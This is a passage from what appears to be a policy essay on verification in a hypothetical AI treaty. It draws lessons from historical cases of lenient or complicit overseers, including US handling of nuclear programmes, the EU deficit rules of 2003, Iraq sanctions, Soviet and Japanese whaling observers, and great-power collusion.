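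Discretion therefore has an advantage in the short run, because a trusting onlooker complies where a published violation would have led it to cheat. Carnegie and Carson expect this advantage to fade with repetition, as the onlooker gradually learns from other sources that violations have gone unreported and stops treating silence as reassurance. The enforcer then has to publish violations at a time when states have less faith in the rules than before. Carnegie and Carson infer this from the one-period model without solving a repeated version, so it is less secure than their other results.

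Whether the holder of a verification layer in an AI treaty reports a violation depends largely on when it detects it. If it detects a forbidden training run halfway through, publicity might still stop the run, and the model predicts that the holder would report it. Once the run is over, the violator has a finished system that it can copy and hide, and nobody can easily verify that it has deleted every copy. A holder that expects other states to respond with their own runs then has a reason to keep quiet. Only states with enough chips could respond this way, which limits the danger, but they are also the states most likely to hold layers. A treaty could remove the holders' discretion by publishing readings automatically, but it would then have to survive news of violations that no one could reverse.

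### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the prediction on how the United States handled what it knew about other countries' attempts to build nuclear weapons. They found thirteen cases of secret military programmes that were active after the rule against new nuclear arsenals emerged in the late 1960s and that the country had not yet revealed through a test or announcement. They used declassified American documents to establish whether officials expected a country to yield to pressure and whether they feared that others would follow its example.

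| | Officials expected pressure to work | Officials expected pressure to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| High risk that others would follow | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990: publicised | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: hidden |

All five programmes that Washington hid fall in the one cell where the model predicts concealment. Israel's is the best documented. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no offer or threat would make it give the weapon up. They worried that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden would reconsider their own restraint. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost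 as dangerous as possession itself". When Israeli prime minister Golda Meir visited that September, the two governments agreed to keep the weapons secret. The story reached the New York Times in July 1970, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the administration had authorised the leak.

India's case is closer to tacit tolerance than the understanding with Meir, which the two governments agreed on. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device and described the test as peaceful. Everyone knew about the explosion, so Washington could hide only its own opinion of it. American intelligence predicted that India would secretly make weapons, but the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to keep its answers to reporters low-key. American diplomats later reminded India that they had not criticised it in public. They had little to threaten India with, since the United States was sending it neither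 food aid nor arms, and they did not expect the Soviet Union to help. An AI verifier could similarly acknowledge that a training run took place but withhold the evidence that it broke the rules.

South Korea was just as likely to provoke its neighbours, but Washington had far more influence over it. In 1975, after learning of the programme, American officials threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and to withhold loans for the country's nuclear industry. They also alerted possible suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. In January 1976 South Korea suspended its negotiations for a plant to extract plutonium, and that December it suspended the whole weapons programme. Brazil was unlikely to yield to pressure, but Washington did not hide its programme either, because only Argentina had much reason to react and the two countries were already talking.

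Carnegie and Carson argue that a wish to protect friends poorly explains which programmes Washington hid. It hid those of India and Iraq, which were not American allies, and publicised those of its friends South Korea and Taiwan. Fear of looking powerless is also a poor explanation, because Washington publicised the Argentine and Brazilian programmes without expecting to stop them. They concede that other motives could have produced the same silence about Pakistan.

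The documents are good evidence that officials reasoned this way, since they were writing for one another and not for the public. The perfect match between prediction and outcome is less impressive, because Carnegie and Carson coded both the conditions and the outcomes themselves, often from the same kind of document, and they count authorised leaks and private warnings to other governments as publicity. All thirteen cases also involve the same enforcer, so they cannot show how other governments behave.

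In these cases the United States was not protecting a forbidden programme of its own, since the nuclear treaty allowed it to keep its weapons, so *T* was close to zero. *H* was low because exposure would not have stopped the programmes, and *C* was high because exposure might have started others. A layer-holder that has a clean record and is sincerely committed to the treaty can still prefer silence, so a treaty's designers would need to do more than exclude the likely cheats.

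### Overseers who may need leniency themselves

In the nuclear cases, the enforcer was lenient because it feared what others would do if they knew about the violation. Overseers can also be lenient because they are breaking the same rule or expect to break it soon. This happened in the European Union (EU) in 2003, over a limit on government borrowing, and the voting record shows how much the violators' support for each other mattered.

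EU governments had agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output. The European Commission, the Union's executive, monitored the figures and recommended action, but the Council, made up of the governments' own ministers, made the decisions. France and Germany were both over the limit. In the autumn of 2003, the Commission recommended that the Council find both countries' action inadequate and give them formal notice to cut their deficits. Formal notice was the last step before possible sanctions.

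The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out the voting rules. Each step needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, and the country concerned could not vote. Only countries that used the euro could vote on formal notice. When the ministers met on 25 November 2003, the Commission's recommendations fell short of the required majority. The Council instead adopted conclusions that held both procedures "in abeyance for the time being".

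According to an American diplomatic cable, republished in part as Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, Germany, Italy, Greece, Belgium, Portugal, Luxembourg and Ireland supported the suspension for France. France and the same six other countries supported it for Germany. Under the vote weights in *Voorbereiding eurogroep* (2003), the eligible countries had 60 votes in each case, and the supporters had 40, exactly the two-thirds they needed. Ten of those 40 came from the other country in breach, so each suspension would have failed if that country had abstained.

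The cable is not the official record, but it is consistent with RFE/RL (2003), which names the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain as opponents of the suspension. Those four countries held the remaining 20 votes.

The voting rule was meant to stop governments from judging themselves, but it let two governments in the same position judge each other. If neither had been able to vote on either case, suspension would have failed with only 30 of 50 votes. But the Commission's proposal for formal notice also had only 30 votes, from Spain, Belgium, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece, so it would have failed as well. A stricter rule could have prevented the suspension without producing any enforcement.

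The cable also describes the motives. German officials privately thought that France had been disdainful of the rules, but a Commission official assumed that Germany would support France anyway. France insisted on equal treatment with Germany. Italy expected its own deficit to be close to 3 per cent in 2004, and the American diplomats attributed its support for suspension to self-interest. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, report that soon afterwards the Council unanimously declined to adopt a Commission recommendation for an early warning to Italy. Because the vote was unanimous, it must have included governments that had opposed the earlier suspension, so an exchange of favours cannot be the whole explanation.

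Germany is an example of a divided state. Its finance minister, Hans Eichel, was fighting his own party and the opposition over budget cuts, and formal notice from Brussels would have humiliated him during that fight. Germany had been the main author of the borrowing rules, but any interest it still had in a strict limit counted for less than the immediate needs of the minister who cast its vote.

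The episode can also be read more generously. Germany argued that it had taken the measures the Council had asked for, and that its deficit had grown because of revised statistics and lower inflation than it had budgeted for. The Council's conclusions were not much softer than the Commission's proposals. Both gave France and Germany until 2005 to correct their deficits. For 2004, the Council asked Germany to cut its deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, by 0.6 percentage points instead of the Commission's 0.8, and France by 0.8 instead of 1.0. The larger concession was procedural, because the Council's version did not bring either country closer to sanctions.

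Governments that had kept to the limit felt that this harmed them. One opponent quoted by the Mail & Guardian complained that France and Germany were "shifting part of the burden of their excessive deficits to our economy". The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003) expressed deep regret at the decision. The objecting governments had more power than a third party would have under an AI treaty, since they had seats on the Council and all the relevant information, but they still lacked the votes.

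The Commission took the Council to court. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), issued on 13 July, annulled the Council's conclusions, which had suspended the procedures and changed the earlier recommendations. But it ruled that the challenge to the Council's failure to adopt the Commission's proposals was inadmissible. The Council could not create its own procedure for sparing France and Germany, but it could apparently achieve much the same by failing to reach a majority. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, read the ruling as leaving the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Dutzler and Hable thought it opened new loopholes for inaction.

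Asking for written explanations had not helped either. In 1997, EU leaders had asked the Council always to give its reasons in writing when it did not act on a Commission recommendation, and to publish how each country had voted. Davies (2003) records that the Commission had a protest entered in the minutes because the Council had rejected its findings without adequate explanation.

The Commission had detected and reported both deficits before the leniency, so the reporting condition was met in this case. But a layer-holder has less reason to report a violation if it expects the treaty's council to excuse it. The borrowing dispute was among allies with much less at stake than military rivals would have, and it shows only that violators with votes may use them to protect each other.

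The United Nations committee that oversaw sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s was lenient for a different reason. Every member of the Security Council sat on it, and it worked by consensus, so any member could block action. Jordan, which depended on Iraqi oil, told the committee in 1991 that it was buying some. The committee "took note" of this, neither approving the trade nor forbidding it. Turkey also imported Iraqi oil. The United States knew about both trades but did not press the committee to stop them, because Jordan and Turkey were its partners and the sanctions had hurt their economies. In 2005, an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that Iraq had earned several times more from oil it sold outside the UN's oil-for-food programme than from kickbacks and surcharges within it.

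The United States was one of the strongest supporters of the sanctions and was not buying smuggled oil itself, but it tolerated the trade because acting against it would have hurt countries it needed. In an AI treaty, a layer-holder might similarly overlook an undeclared data centre in an allied state that hosts its military bases.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate

The earlier comparison between extra layers and an outside observer assumed a 10 per cent chance of joint silence. The historical rate at which layer-holders tolerate violations would be a better basis for that figure, but successful silence leaves no public record. When no one accuses anyone, an outsider cannot tell whether the parties complied, cheated without detection, or cheated and were detected by someone who let it pass.

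The resulting error could be large. Suppose historians know of 20 violations that a rival exposed and 5 that a rival saw and tolerated. Tolerance then appears to account for 5 cases in 25, or 20 per cent. If only half of all tolerated violations come to light, the true number of tolerated violations is 10 and the rate is 33 per cent. If only one in ten comes to light, the true number is 50 and the rate is 71 per cent. The 25 known cases are compatible with all three rates.

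The nuclear cases have this problem too. The share of hidden programmes, five out of thirteen or 38 per cent, is not an estimate of how often enforcers stay silent, because Carnegie and Carson built their list from nuclear programmes that scholars already knew about. The list could not include any programme that Washington hid and that never became public. They also left out Yugoslavia, because key American documents remain classified and they could not establish what Washington knew or how it responded. A government is likely to keep a file closed for longest when the silence still matters to it. American concealment of Iraq's programme in the 1980s became apparent only after the 1991 Gulf War led to the discovery of how far it had advanced.

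Other errors could make tolerance appear more common than it is. A long delay may look like tolerance when analysts were unsure, as they seem to have been during the early tests of Russia's 9M729 missile. Researchers may also look harder for cover-ups than for routine accusations. These errors are probably smaller than the error from cases that never become public.

To identify tolerance with confidence, a researcher needs evidence of the violation and separate evidence that the overseer knew about it and chose not to report it. Governments rarely release both. After 1972, the Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's whaling expeditions. This is one of the few cases where enough evidence has become public to compare what happened with what the observers reported.

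## Soviet and Japanese whaling observers after 1972

In 1946, 15 countries signed a convention meant to keep whaling sustainable. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers it, set catch limits and seasons, protected some species entirely, and banned killing whales below a minimum length. For more than twenty years, each country reported its own catches, and no outsider checked them. In 1972, the IWC began the International Observer Scheme, which put a foreign observer on every factory ship, the large vessel on which a whaling fleet cuts up the whales its catcher boats kill. Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships.

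Both countries had been falsifying their records, and the scheme gave each rival a layer of verification that could reveal the other's violations. It therefore comes close to a direct test of adversarial separation when both sides are cheating.

### What the two countries were hiding

Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and did not report about 178,700 of them, according to *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014). The paper's tables give a slightly lower unreported total of 177,130. The largest gap was for humpbacks in the Antarctic, where the Soviet Union killed 48,721 and reported 2,710. Two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon closed because too few whales were left.

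The Soviet planning system encouraged illegal whaling. Whalers who met their production targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often set the next target at the level of the last catch. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and kept candid records of the violations. On the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1966, they counted 4,391 illegally caught whales in a catch of 6,006, or 73 per cent. But they answered to the ministry whose targets made the violations necessary. When inspectors on the same fleet began to penalise illegal catches in 1968, they were told to work with the captains to meet the target.

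A secret report from another fleet, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, cited an estimate, presented at a meeting in Moscow in September 1961, that 60 per cent of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules. The scientists who wrote the report thought that international inspection might come soon, and predicted that humpbacks would then disappear from the catch. The fleet killed 5,046 whales that season, of which 2,176 were humpbacks.

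Japan's known violations were smaller. Its whalers recorded undersized sperm whales as legal ones, and its land stations also falsified the numbers and sexes of their catches. Soviet officials apparently knew about some of this. Alexei Yablokov, a Russian scientist who later helped reveal the Soviet catches, told the British biologist Sidney Holt that the information had come unofficially from Japanese colleagues.

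### Suspicion without accusation

Other IWC members had good reason to suspect the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the IWC asked Holt and two other scientists to assess the Antarctic whale populations. In other countries' records, the average whale was getting shorter and whalers were catching fewer whales per day. The Soviet figures were, as Holt put it, "all over the place", so the three left most of them out. In 1963 the IWC noted a sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia, which Ivashchenko and Clapham believe only large illegal catches could plausibly explain. Norwegian whalers had already said at meetings in Norway in 1960 that the Soviet Union must be ignoring the rules.

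Nobody formally objected at the IWC. The Norwegians feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreements, which made *C*, the cost of speaking, high. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and the whaling countries resisted creating one. The IWC had no means of enforcement either, so it could do little with an accusation, and *H*, the harm that speaking would prevent, was low.

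Japan did expose an outsider in the mid-1950s, when it gave the IWC documents proving illegal catches by the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship belonging to the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis. The ship sailed under the Panamanian flag for a company in Uruguay, which was not an IWC member. Exposing it did not risk breaking up the convention or provoking a fellow member to examine Japanese catches.

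### Seventeen years of delay

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the IWC did not accept a scheme until 1971. Procedure accounted for some of the delay, but Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute much of it to the Soviet Union, often with help from Japan. From 1959 to 1961, while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention, Soviet delegates refused to discuss observers until all the Antarctic whaling countries were equally bound. They then wanted to wait until five governments had ratified an agreement on how to share the catch. Alexander Ishkov, the Soviet fisheries minister and representative to the IWC, insisted that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries, although none of the other four countries in the catch-sharing agreement was communist.

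In October 1963, all five governments signed the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*, which could take effect only once every signatory had accepted it. The UK Parliament's record of the agreement (1963) lists acceptances from Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, but only a signature from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union now demanded a new division of the catch before it would accept. Japan had bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets to obtain their shares, and would not discuss a new division until everyone had accepted the observer rules and a catch limit. The agreement lapsed after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation.

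Its text still shows what kind of observer the whaling governments had in mind. He would rank as a senior officer, with the right to examine the ship's records and check the species, size, sex and number of the whales, but he could not interfere with the whaling. He would show his report on any violations to the ship's master and the senior national inspector, who could attach comments before it went to the IWC. If he thought a violation serious enough, he would inform the IWC at once.

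Only governments with a fleet in the Antarctic that season could nominate observers, and the IWC had to choose from their nominees. An observer was to take instructions only from the IWC, which would pay him £750 a season. But his own government could add to this, and each appointment lasted only one season, so a government that disliked his reports could decline to nominate him again. Choosing observers at random would not have solved this as long as whaling governments nominated all the candidates.

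The delay also affected which countries could observe each other. In 1964–65, Norway still had four fleets in the Antarctic, so a Norwegian observer might have sailed on a Soviet ship. By the time the scheme began, fewer countries were whaling, and the Soviet Union and Japan had agreed to exchange observers.

### What changed in 1972

Large-scale illegal Soviet whaling ended after the observer scheme began. In each of the four Antarctic seasons before the scheme, Soviet fleets had caught more than twice their quota. The quota was below 1,000 "blue whale units", where one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. The true catch was 2,674 units in 1968–69 and 2,134 in 1971–72, not counting thousands of sperm whales. Observers were probably not the only reason for the change. The fleets had already exhausted several whale populations, and four of the five remaining Soviet fleets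 stopped whaling between 1975 and 1979, partly because whales were scarce and some of the ships were old. But the fleets had still exceeded their quota in the season just before the observers arrived, despite the scarcity.

The evidence on Japan comes from sperm whale lengths. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared Japan's official figures for the Southern Hemisphere with the true, formerly secret records of one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. Until 1972, whalers could not legally take a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long.

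| Females longer than 11.5 metres | 1960–71 | From 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese fleets, as reported | 5,686 of 5,799 (98.1%) | 152 of 1,665 (9.1%), to 1979 |
| *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, true records | 153 of 5,536 (2.8%) | 171 of 4,153 (4.1%), to 1975 |

The Japanese figures for 1960–71 are not credible. The two countries hunted in much the same waters, and Soviet crews had good reason to look for large animals because their targets depended on output. Yet Japan claimed 37 times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleet took. It also recorded 88.5 per cent of its females in a half-metre band just above the legal minimum. Males show a similar pattern. Japan reported 99.6 per cent as legal-sized before 1972, but just under two-thirds as longer than 11.5 metres afterwards.

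Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute the sudden fall to the observers, who made cheating harder. They mention that the IWC also cut the minimum length to 9.2 metres in 1972, but they do not consider this as an explanation. A whaler who had to lie about the length of a ten-metre female in 1971 could report it honestly a year later. The fall from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent therefore confirms that the earlier figures were false, but it can't show how much of the new honesty was due to the observers.

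The later length data partly separate the two explanations. If Japanese whalers had kept exaggerating lengths, false measurements should have piled up just above the new limit of 9.2 metres. Clapham and Ivashchenko instead found a normal-looking spread, very similar to the Soviet one. This suggests that the observers made some difference, although fewer females fell below the new limit, so there was less to conceal. Neither explanation clearly accounts for Japan's share of large females, which was still 20.4 per cent in 1972 before dropping to 7.5 per cent in 1973.

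The North Pacific data have the same weakness. According to *What's the catch?*, Japan reported 97.3 per cent of the females it caught in 1968 and 1969 as legal-sized, compared with 6.6 per cent in the Soviet catch. In its summary of this research, the Alaska Fisheries Science Center notes that the two countries' length data became much more alike after 1972, when the minimum legal length changed there too.

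Soviet falsification had contributed to the lower minimum size. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized females but reported males instead. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

### Distraction, overwork and complicity

Some illegal Soviet whaling continued under the scheme. From mid-July to mid-September 1972, Soviet whalers killed 17 blue whales, a protected species, between 96 and 626 nautical miles off Oregon and Washington. They reported none of these catches, which remained unknown until *New data on Soviet catches of blue (Balaenoptera musculus) and right whales* described them decades later.

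Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how a Soviet ship's crew hid a blue whale that year. One crewman held a party for his absent wife's birthday and plied the Japanese observer with vodka while the others cut up the whale. Catcher boats radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale, and the crew had to keep the observer off the landing deck for only about half an hour. Phillip Clapham told The Japan Times (2016) that ships' officers used similar "celebrations" to draw observers into their cabins.

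Overwork made this easier, because the observer was responsible for monitoring operations 24 hours a day. The crews knew when he was asleep or drinking and landed illegal whales then, so he could miss nearly all of them. If they had landed whales at random times, an observer who watched the deck for 16 hours a day would have missed only a third. Similarly, an AI developer that knew when a sensor was offline could run an undeclared job during that time.

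Other observers knew what was happening and helped to hide it. Crews sometimes killed three undersized whales and recorded them as two larger ones. Clapham told Hakai Magazine that Japanese observers would ask for the "score" and hear that it was "3-2". The false entry made the recorded lengths legal and left one whale out of the count, while the meat and oil still roughly matched the number of whales declared.

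These failures call for different remedies. A second observer, working in shifts with the first, would have made distraction much harder and reduced the overwork, but would have done little about complicity if both had the same reasons for silence. It can be hard to tell which failure occurred in a particular case. Hakai Magazine leaves open whether the observer at the birthday party failed to notice the blue whale or preferred not to.

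Japan had at least two reasons to keep quiet about Soviet violations. It was buying whale meat from the Soviet Union at sea, so an observer who stopped an illegal catch might also have reduced Japan's supply. Soviet observers on Japanese ships could also have retaliated by reporting Japanese violations, as the repeated-game condition describes. Soviet cheating did Japan some harm, because the two countries hunted some of the same whales, but it did so slowly, by reducing future catches.

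There is better evidence for the meat trade than for an agreement to exchange silence for meat. Nobody has produced such an agreement, or an order from Tokyo for observers to overlook violations. The complicity could have been tacit tolerance between governments, collusion, or the personal choice of men who had worked in the industry and sympathised with the crews. Accounts of it come mainly from the Soviet side, and former Soviet biologists have an obvious reason to share the blame, although they had by then revealed far worse about their own country.

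In 2009, the biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues presented evidence to the IWC that falsification had continued well after 1972 with the inspectors' complicity. *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a one-page response by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, identified a major failing in how the scheme chose its observers. They came only from countries that had bilateral agreements with each other and a vested interest in the whaling under inspection. The response concluded that no future inspection system should return to this scheme, and proposed investigating whether enough records survived to show how much falsification took place after 1972.

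### The biologists who kept the real records

The true Soviet catches became known through Soviet biologists who had sailed with the fleets, not through the observers or the IWC's members. According to Science (2009), the biologists recorded each whale correctly and handed their data to KGB officers, who prepared a second set of books with false figures for the IWC. The biologists had to sign a pledge never to release what they knew.

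Several Soviet scientists preserved the real catch figures. Dimitri Tormosov removed nearly 60,000 pages from his laboratory, one at a time, and stored them in his potato cellar. Each page recorded the death of one whale. Mikhalev sent copies of the true records to colleagues in other laboratories and lost his research post after complaining loudly about the false ones. The comparison of Japanese and Soviet sperm whale catches uses the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* records that Tormosov saved.

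The biologists could not safely publish any of this under Soviet rule. Alfred Berzin, who helped to write the secret *Sovetskaya Rossiya* report, condemned the illegal whaling in internal documents but kept his promise of secrecy. He also served as the whaling expert for a regional body that kept such information out of print. In November 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Yablokov, by then science adviser to Russian president Boris Yeltsin, revealed the illegal hunt to a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas. According to the editors' foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), former leaders of the hunt destroyed much of the data to keep it from becoming public.

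The disclosure came 45 years after the hunt and its violations began in 1948, and more than 20 years after the observers went aboard. The IWC was not told until 2009 that some of those observers had been complicit. The biologists' records are a good argument for protecting whistleblowers under an AI treaty, though they saved no whales while the hunt was going on.

The surviving evidence is also lopsided. Russia's archives opened after a change of regime and Japan's did not, so much less is known about what Soviet observers saw on Japanese ships. Ivashchenko and Clapham wrote that no evidence had emerged of illegal catches by Japan's ocean-going fleets beyond the falsification already found. The Soviet observers' silence could mean that those fleets mostly obeyed the rules after 1972, or that the observers were as willing to overlook violations as some of their Japanese counterparts.

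### Rivals who traded in whale meat

The strongest evidence for separation is how hard the Soviet Union tried to avoid it. Its own scientists expected observers to end the humpback hunt, and its government spent years finding reasons to keep them off its ships. The government is unlikely to have done this if it expected every foreign observer to be useless. A crew could hide one whale by giving an observer vodka, but it could hardly have hidden the more than 12,000 humpbacks that two fleets killed in an average season from 1959 to 1961. An observer willing to overlook a few undersized whales might also have refused to overlook a catch that large, which would have been much harder to explain if it came out.

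Separation could similarly make it much harder to hide a huge forbidden training run at an inspected data centre, even if the inspectors were lax. It would help less against small violations, which an inspector could miss or excuse one at a time. That is a serious weakness if the violations add up, as they can when a developer splits one training run into many jobs.

The Soviet Union and Japan were on opposite sides of the Cold War but had similar interests in whaling. Both wanted high catches and had falsified their data, and the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Their political distrust therefore did not give every observer a reason to report what he saw, which is the case against relying on rivalry for verification. AI treaty parties could have the same problem if the state that inspects a data centre also buys computing power or AI models from its operator.

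The 1963 agreement made such shared interests more likely because only governments with whaling fleets in the Antarctic could nominate observers. Whaling countries had the necessary expertise, but they also had the most to lose from strict enforcement. Australia and New Zealand had reason to expose illegal catches, since they had lost their humpback whaling industries partly because of the Soviet hunt, but neither could have nominated an observer under the agreement.

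## Great powers acting together against third parties

Soviet and Japanese whalers harmed Australia and New Zealand without needing a plan to harm them. Great powers can also deliberately cooperate at other states' expense while remaining rivals. They can write rules that favour themselves or jointly enforce rules on others, neither of which is cheating, or they can cheat by jointly hiding violations from others.

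Suppose the United States and China draft an AI treaty that caps new training runs but lets every state keep the models it already has. The treaty favours the countries with the most advanced models, but other governments can read the text and refuse to sign, or demand something in return for signing. If the two powers then cut off chips to a country that breaks the cap, they are enforcing the rule, and that country knows who is punishing it and why. But if each lets the other exceed the cap while both certify that everyone is complying, the other members cannot object because they don't know about the violation.

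Most of the historical evidence is about great powers writing and enforcing rules together. It shows that rivals can cooperate against third parties. It is weaker evidence that they would hide each other's violations, because each would then have to accept the other's cheating.

### The bargain behind the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and requires all other members to do without. Some scholars see the treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Others see it as a grand bargain, in which states without the weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model, which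 *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) discusses.

In the model, most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than have every state get them, so they comply as long as others do. A few want the weapons regardless, and the superpowers have to stop them. Each superpower needs the other's cooperation, partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly because a superpower that denied the bomb to its allies would be at a disadvantage if its rival armed its own.

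The model depends on both the cartel and the bargain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 states could build nuclear weapons and stopping each one takes 4 units of resources. Stopping all 20 would take 80 units, or 40 per superpower. If 17 comply voluntarily, stopping the other three takes 12, or 6 per superpower. A superpower that values the result at 10 would spend 6, but not the 40 needed without voluntary compliance or the 12 needed to stop the three alone.

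The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Then France, newly armed with them, quarrelled with NATO, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union. These quarrels taught both superpowers that nuclear allies are hard to control. In the example, if each superpower had valued the result at only 5 before the quarrels, it would have refused to give up 6 for it then but agreed to afterwards.

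The negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had to settle whether West Germany could share in nuclear weapons. NATO members had discussed a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed it. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had largely agreed in private on Article I, which forbids nuclear states to hand over weapons or control of them to anyone. The United States gave up the plan for the fleet. In August 1967, the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Other states won changes there, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

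Coe and Vaynman also found that both superpowers pressed reluctant states to join the treaty, and that neither offered help or reassurance to states seeking the bomb. This is a demanding test of their cooperation, because each superpower could have gained an ally by protecting a state that the other was threatening. They also concluded that the treaty and its enforcement slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Their model suggests that many weaker states might have welcomed this, because a government can more easily give up the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from building one.

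Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation collusion because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. But the superpowers were hiding their cooperation, not violations of the treaty, which allowed both to keep their weapons. Coe and Vaynman's evidence does not show that either superpower concealed cheating by the other.

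### What drove the superpowers together?

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in the same forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts Coe and Vaynman's claim that trouble with France and China was the main cause. By the 1960s, the Soviet Union was approaching strategic parity, the ability to strike the United States with nuclear weapons much as the United States could strike it. The two therefore had to stabilise their rivalry in Europe, above all by keeping nuclear weapons out of German hands. Nuti sees their cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons as partly a result of that wider settlement.

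Soviet policy towards India supports Nuti's emphasis on Germany. He cites Balazs Szalontai's *The Elephant in the Room* (2011), which describes Soviet irritation at India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968. Moscow feared the criticism would encourage West Germany to resist the treaty too. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

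Nuti also objects that Coe and Vaynman divide the world too neatly into nuclear and non-nuclear states and pay too little attention to how policies changed over time. Both superpowers sometimes tolerated a nuclear programme they might have opposed in other circumstances. He concludes that non-proliferation gave way when it clashed with a more urgent strategic aim. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer, asks how the model fits earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s and the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. If that cooperation counts, the change in the 1960s was less abrupt than Coe and Vaynman suggest.

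These objections affect what third states could expect from an AI treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, joint enforcement should be fairly steady once both powers want it. If Nuti is right, enforcement could weaken whenever one of them needed a friendly government more than it needed the rule. Maddux and Macdonald's forum also leaves open whether the model applies to newer pairs of rivals. Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

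### The Kalahari test site

In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had found what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence examined the site and shared the suspicion. Within days the Soviet news agency TASS made the accusation public, and the United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa not to test. On 23 August, President Jimmy Carter told reporters that South Africa had promised that no test would take place.

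The Soviet Union had good reasons to report the site. It had no friendly relationship with South Africa to protect, and the accusation embarrassed Western governments that had closer ties there. But the Soviet Union also gave its main rival private information that helped it act. South Africa had not signed the NPT, so this was joint enforcement against a state outside the treaty.

The pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs. It had already dismantled them when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993. Carnegie and Carson classify South Africa's weapons programme as one that Washington hid. The Kalahari episode does not fit that classification well, although Washington could hardly have hidden the test site once Moscow had announced it.

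A similar arrangement for AI could work well against violations by any country except the powers that run it. If Chinese intelligence found an undeclared data centre in a country friendly to the United States, China would have good reason to tell the US government, and to tell the press if the US government did nothing.

### German rearmament in the Soviet Union

The German–Soviet arrangement of 1922 to 1933 is closer to joint concealment. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. Allied inspectors searched for violations in Germany until January 1927 but had no access to the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. Germany and the Soviet Union restored diplomatic relations at Rapallo in April 1922, and their armies soon began to exploit this gap.

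| Site | Work began | What Germany did there |
|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk, south of Moscow | 1925 | Trained fighter pilots and tested aircraft |
| Tomka, near Volsk on the Volga | 1928 | Tested poison gas and ways of spreading it |
| Kama, near Kazan | 1929 | Trained tank officers and tested prototypes |

The German army disguised its part in this. Officers left the army on paper and travelled as civilians, and engineers called the tank prototypes tractors. The army gained pilots, designs and experience it could not have acquired at home without risking discovery, and it used all of them when Germany later rearmed openly. The Soviet Union gained money, training for its own officers, and a close look at German equipment and methods.

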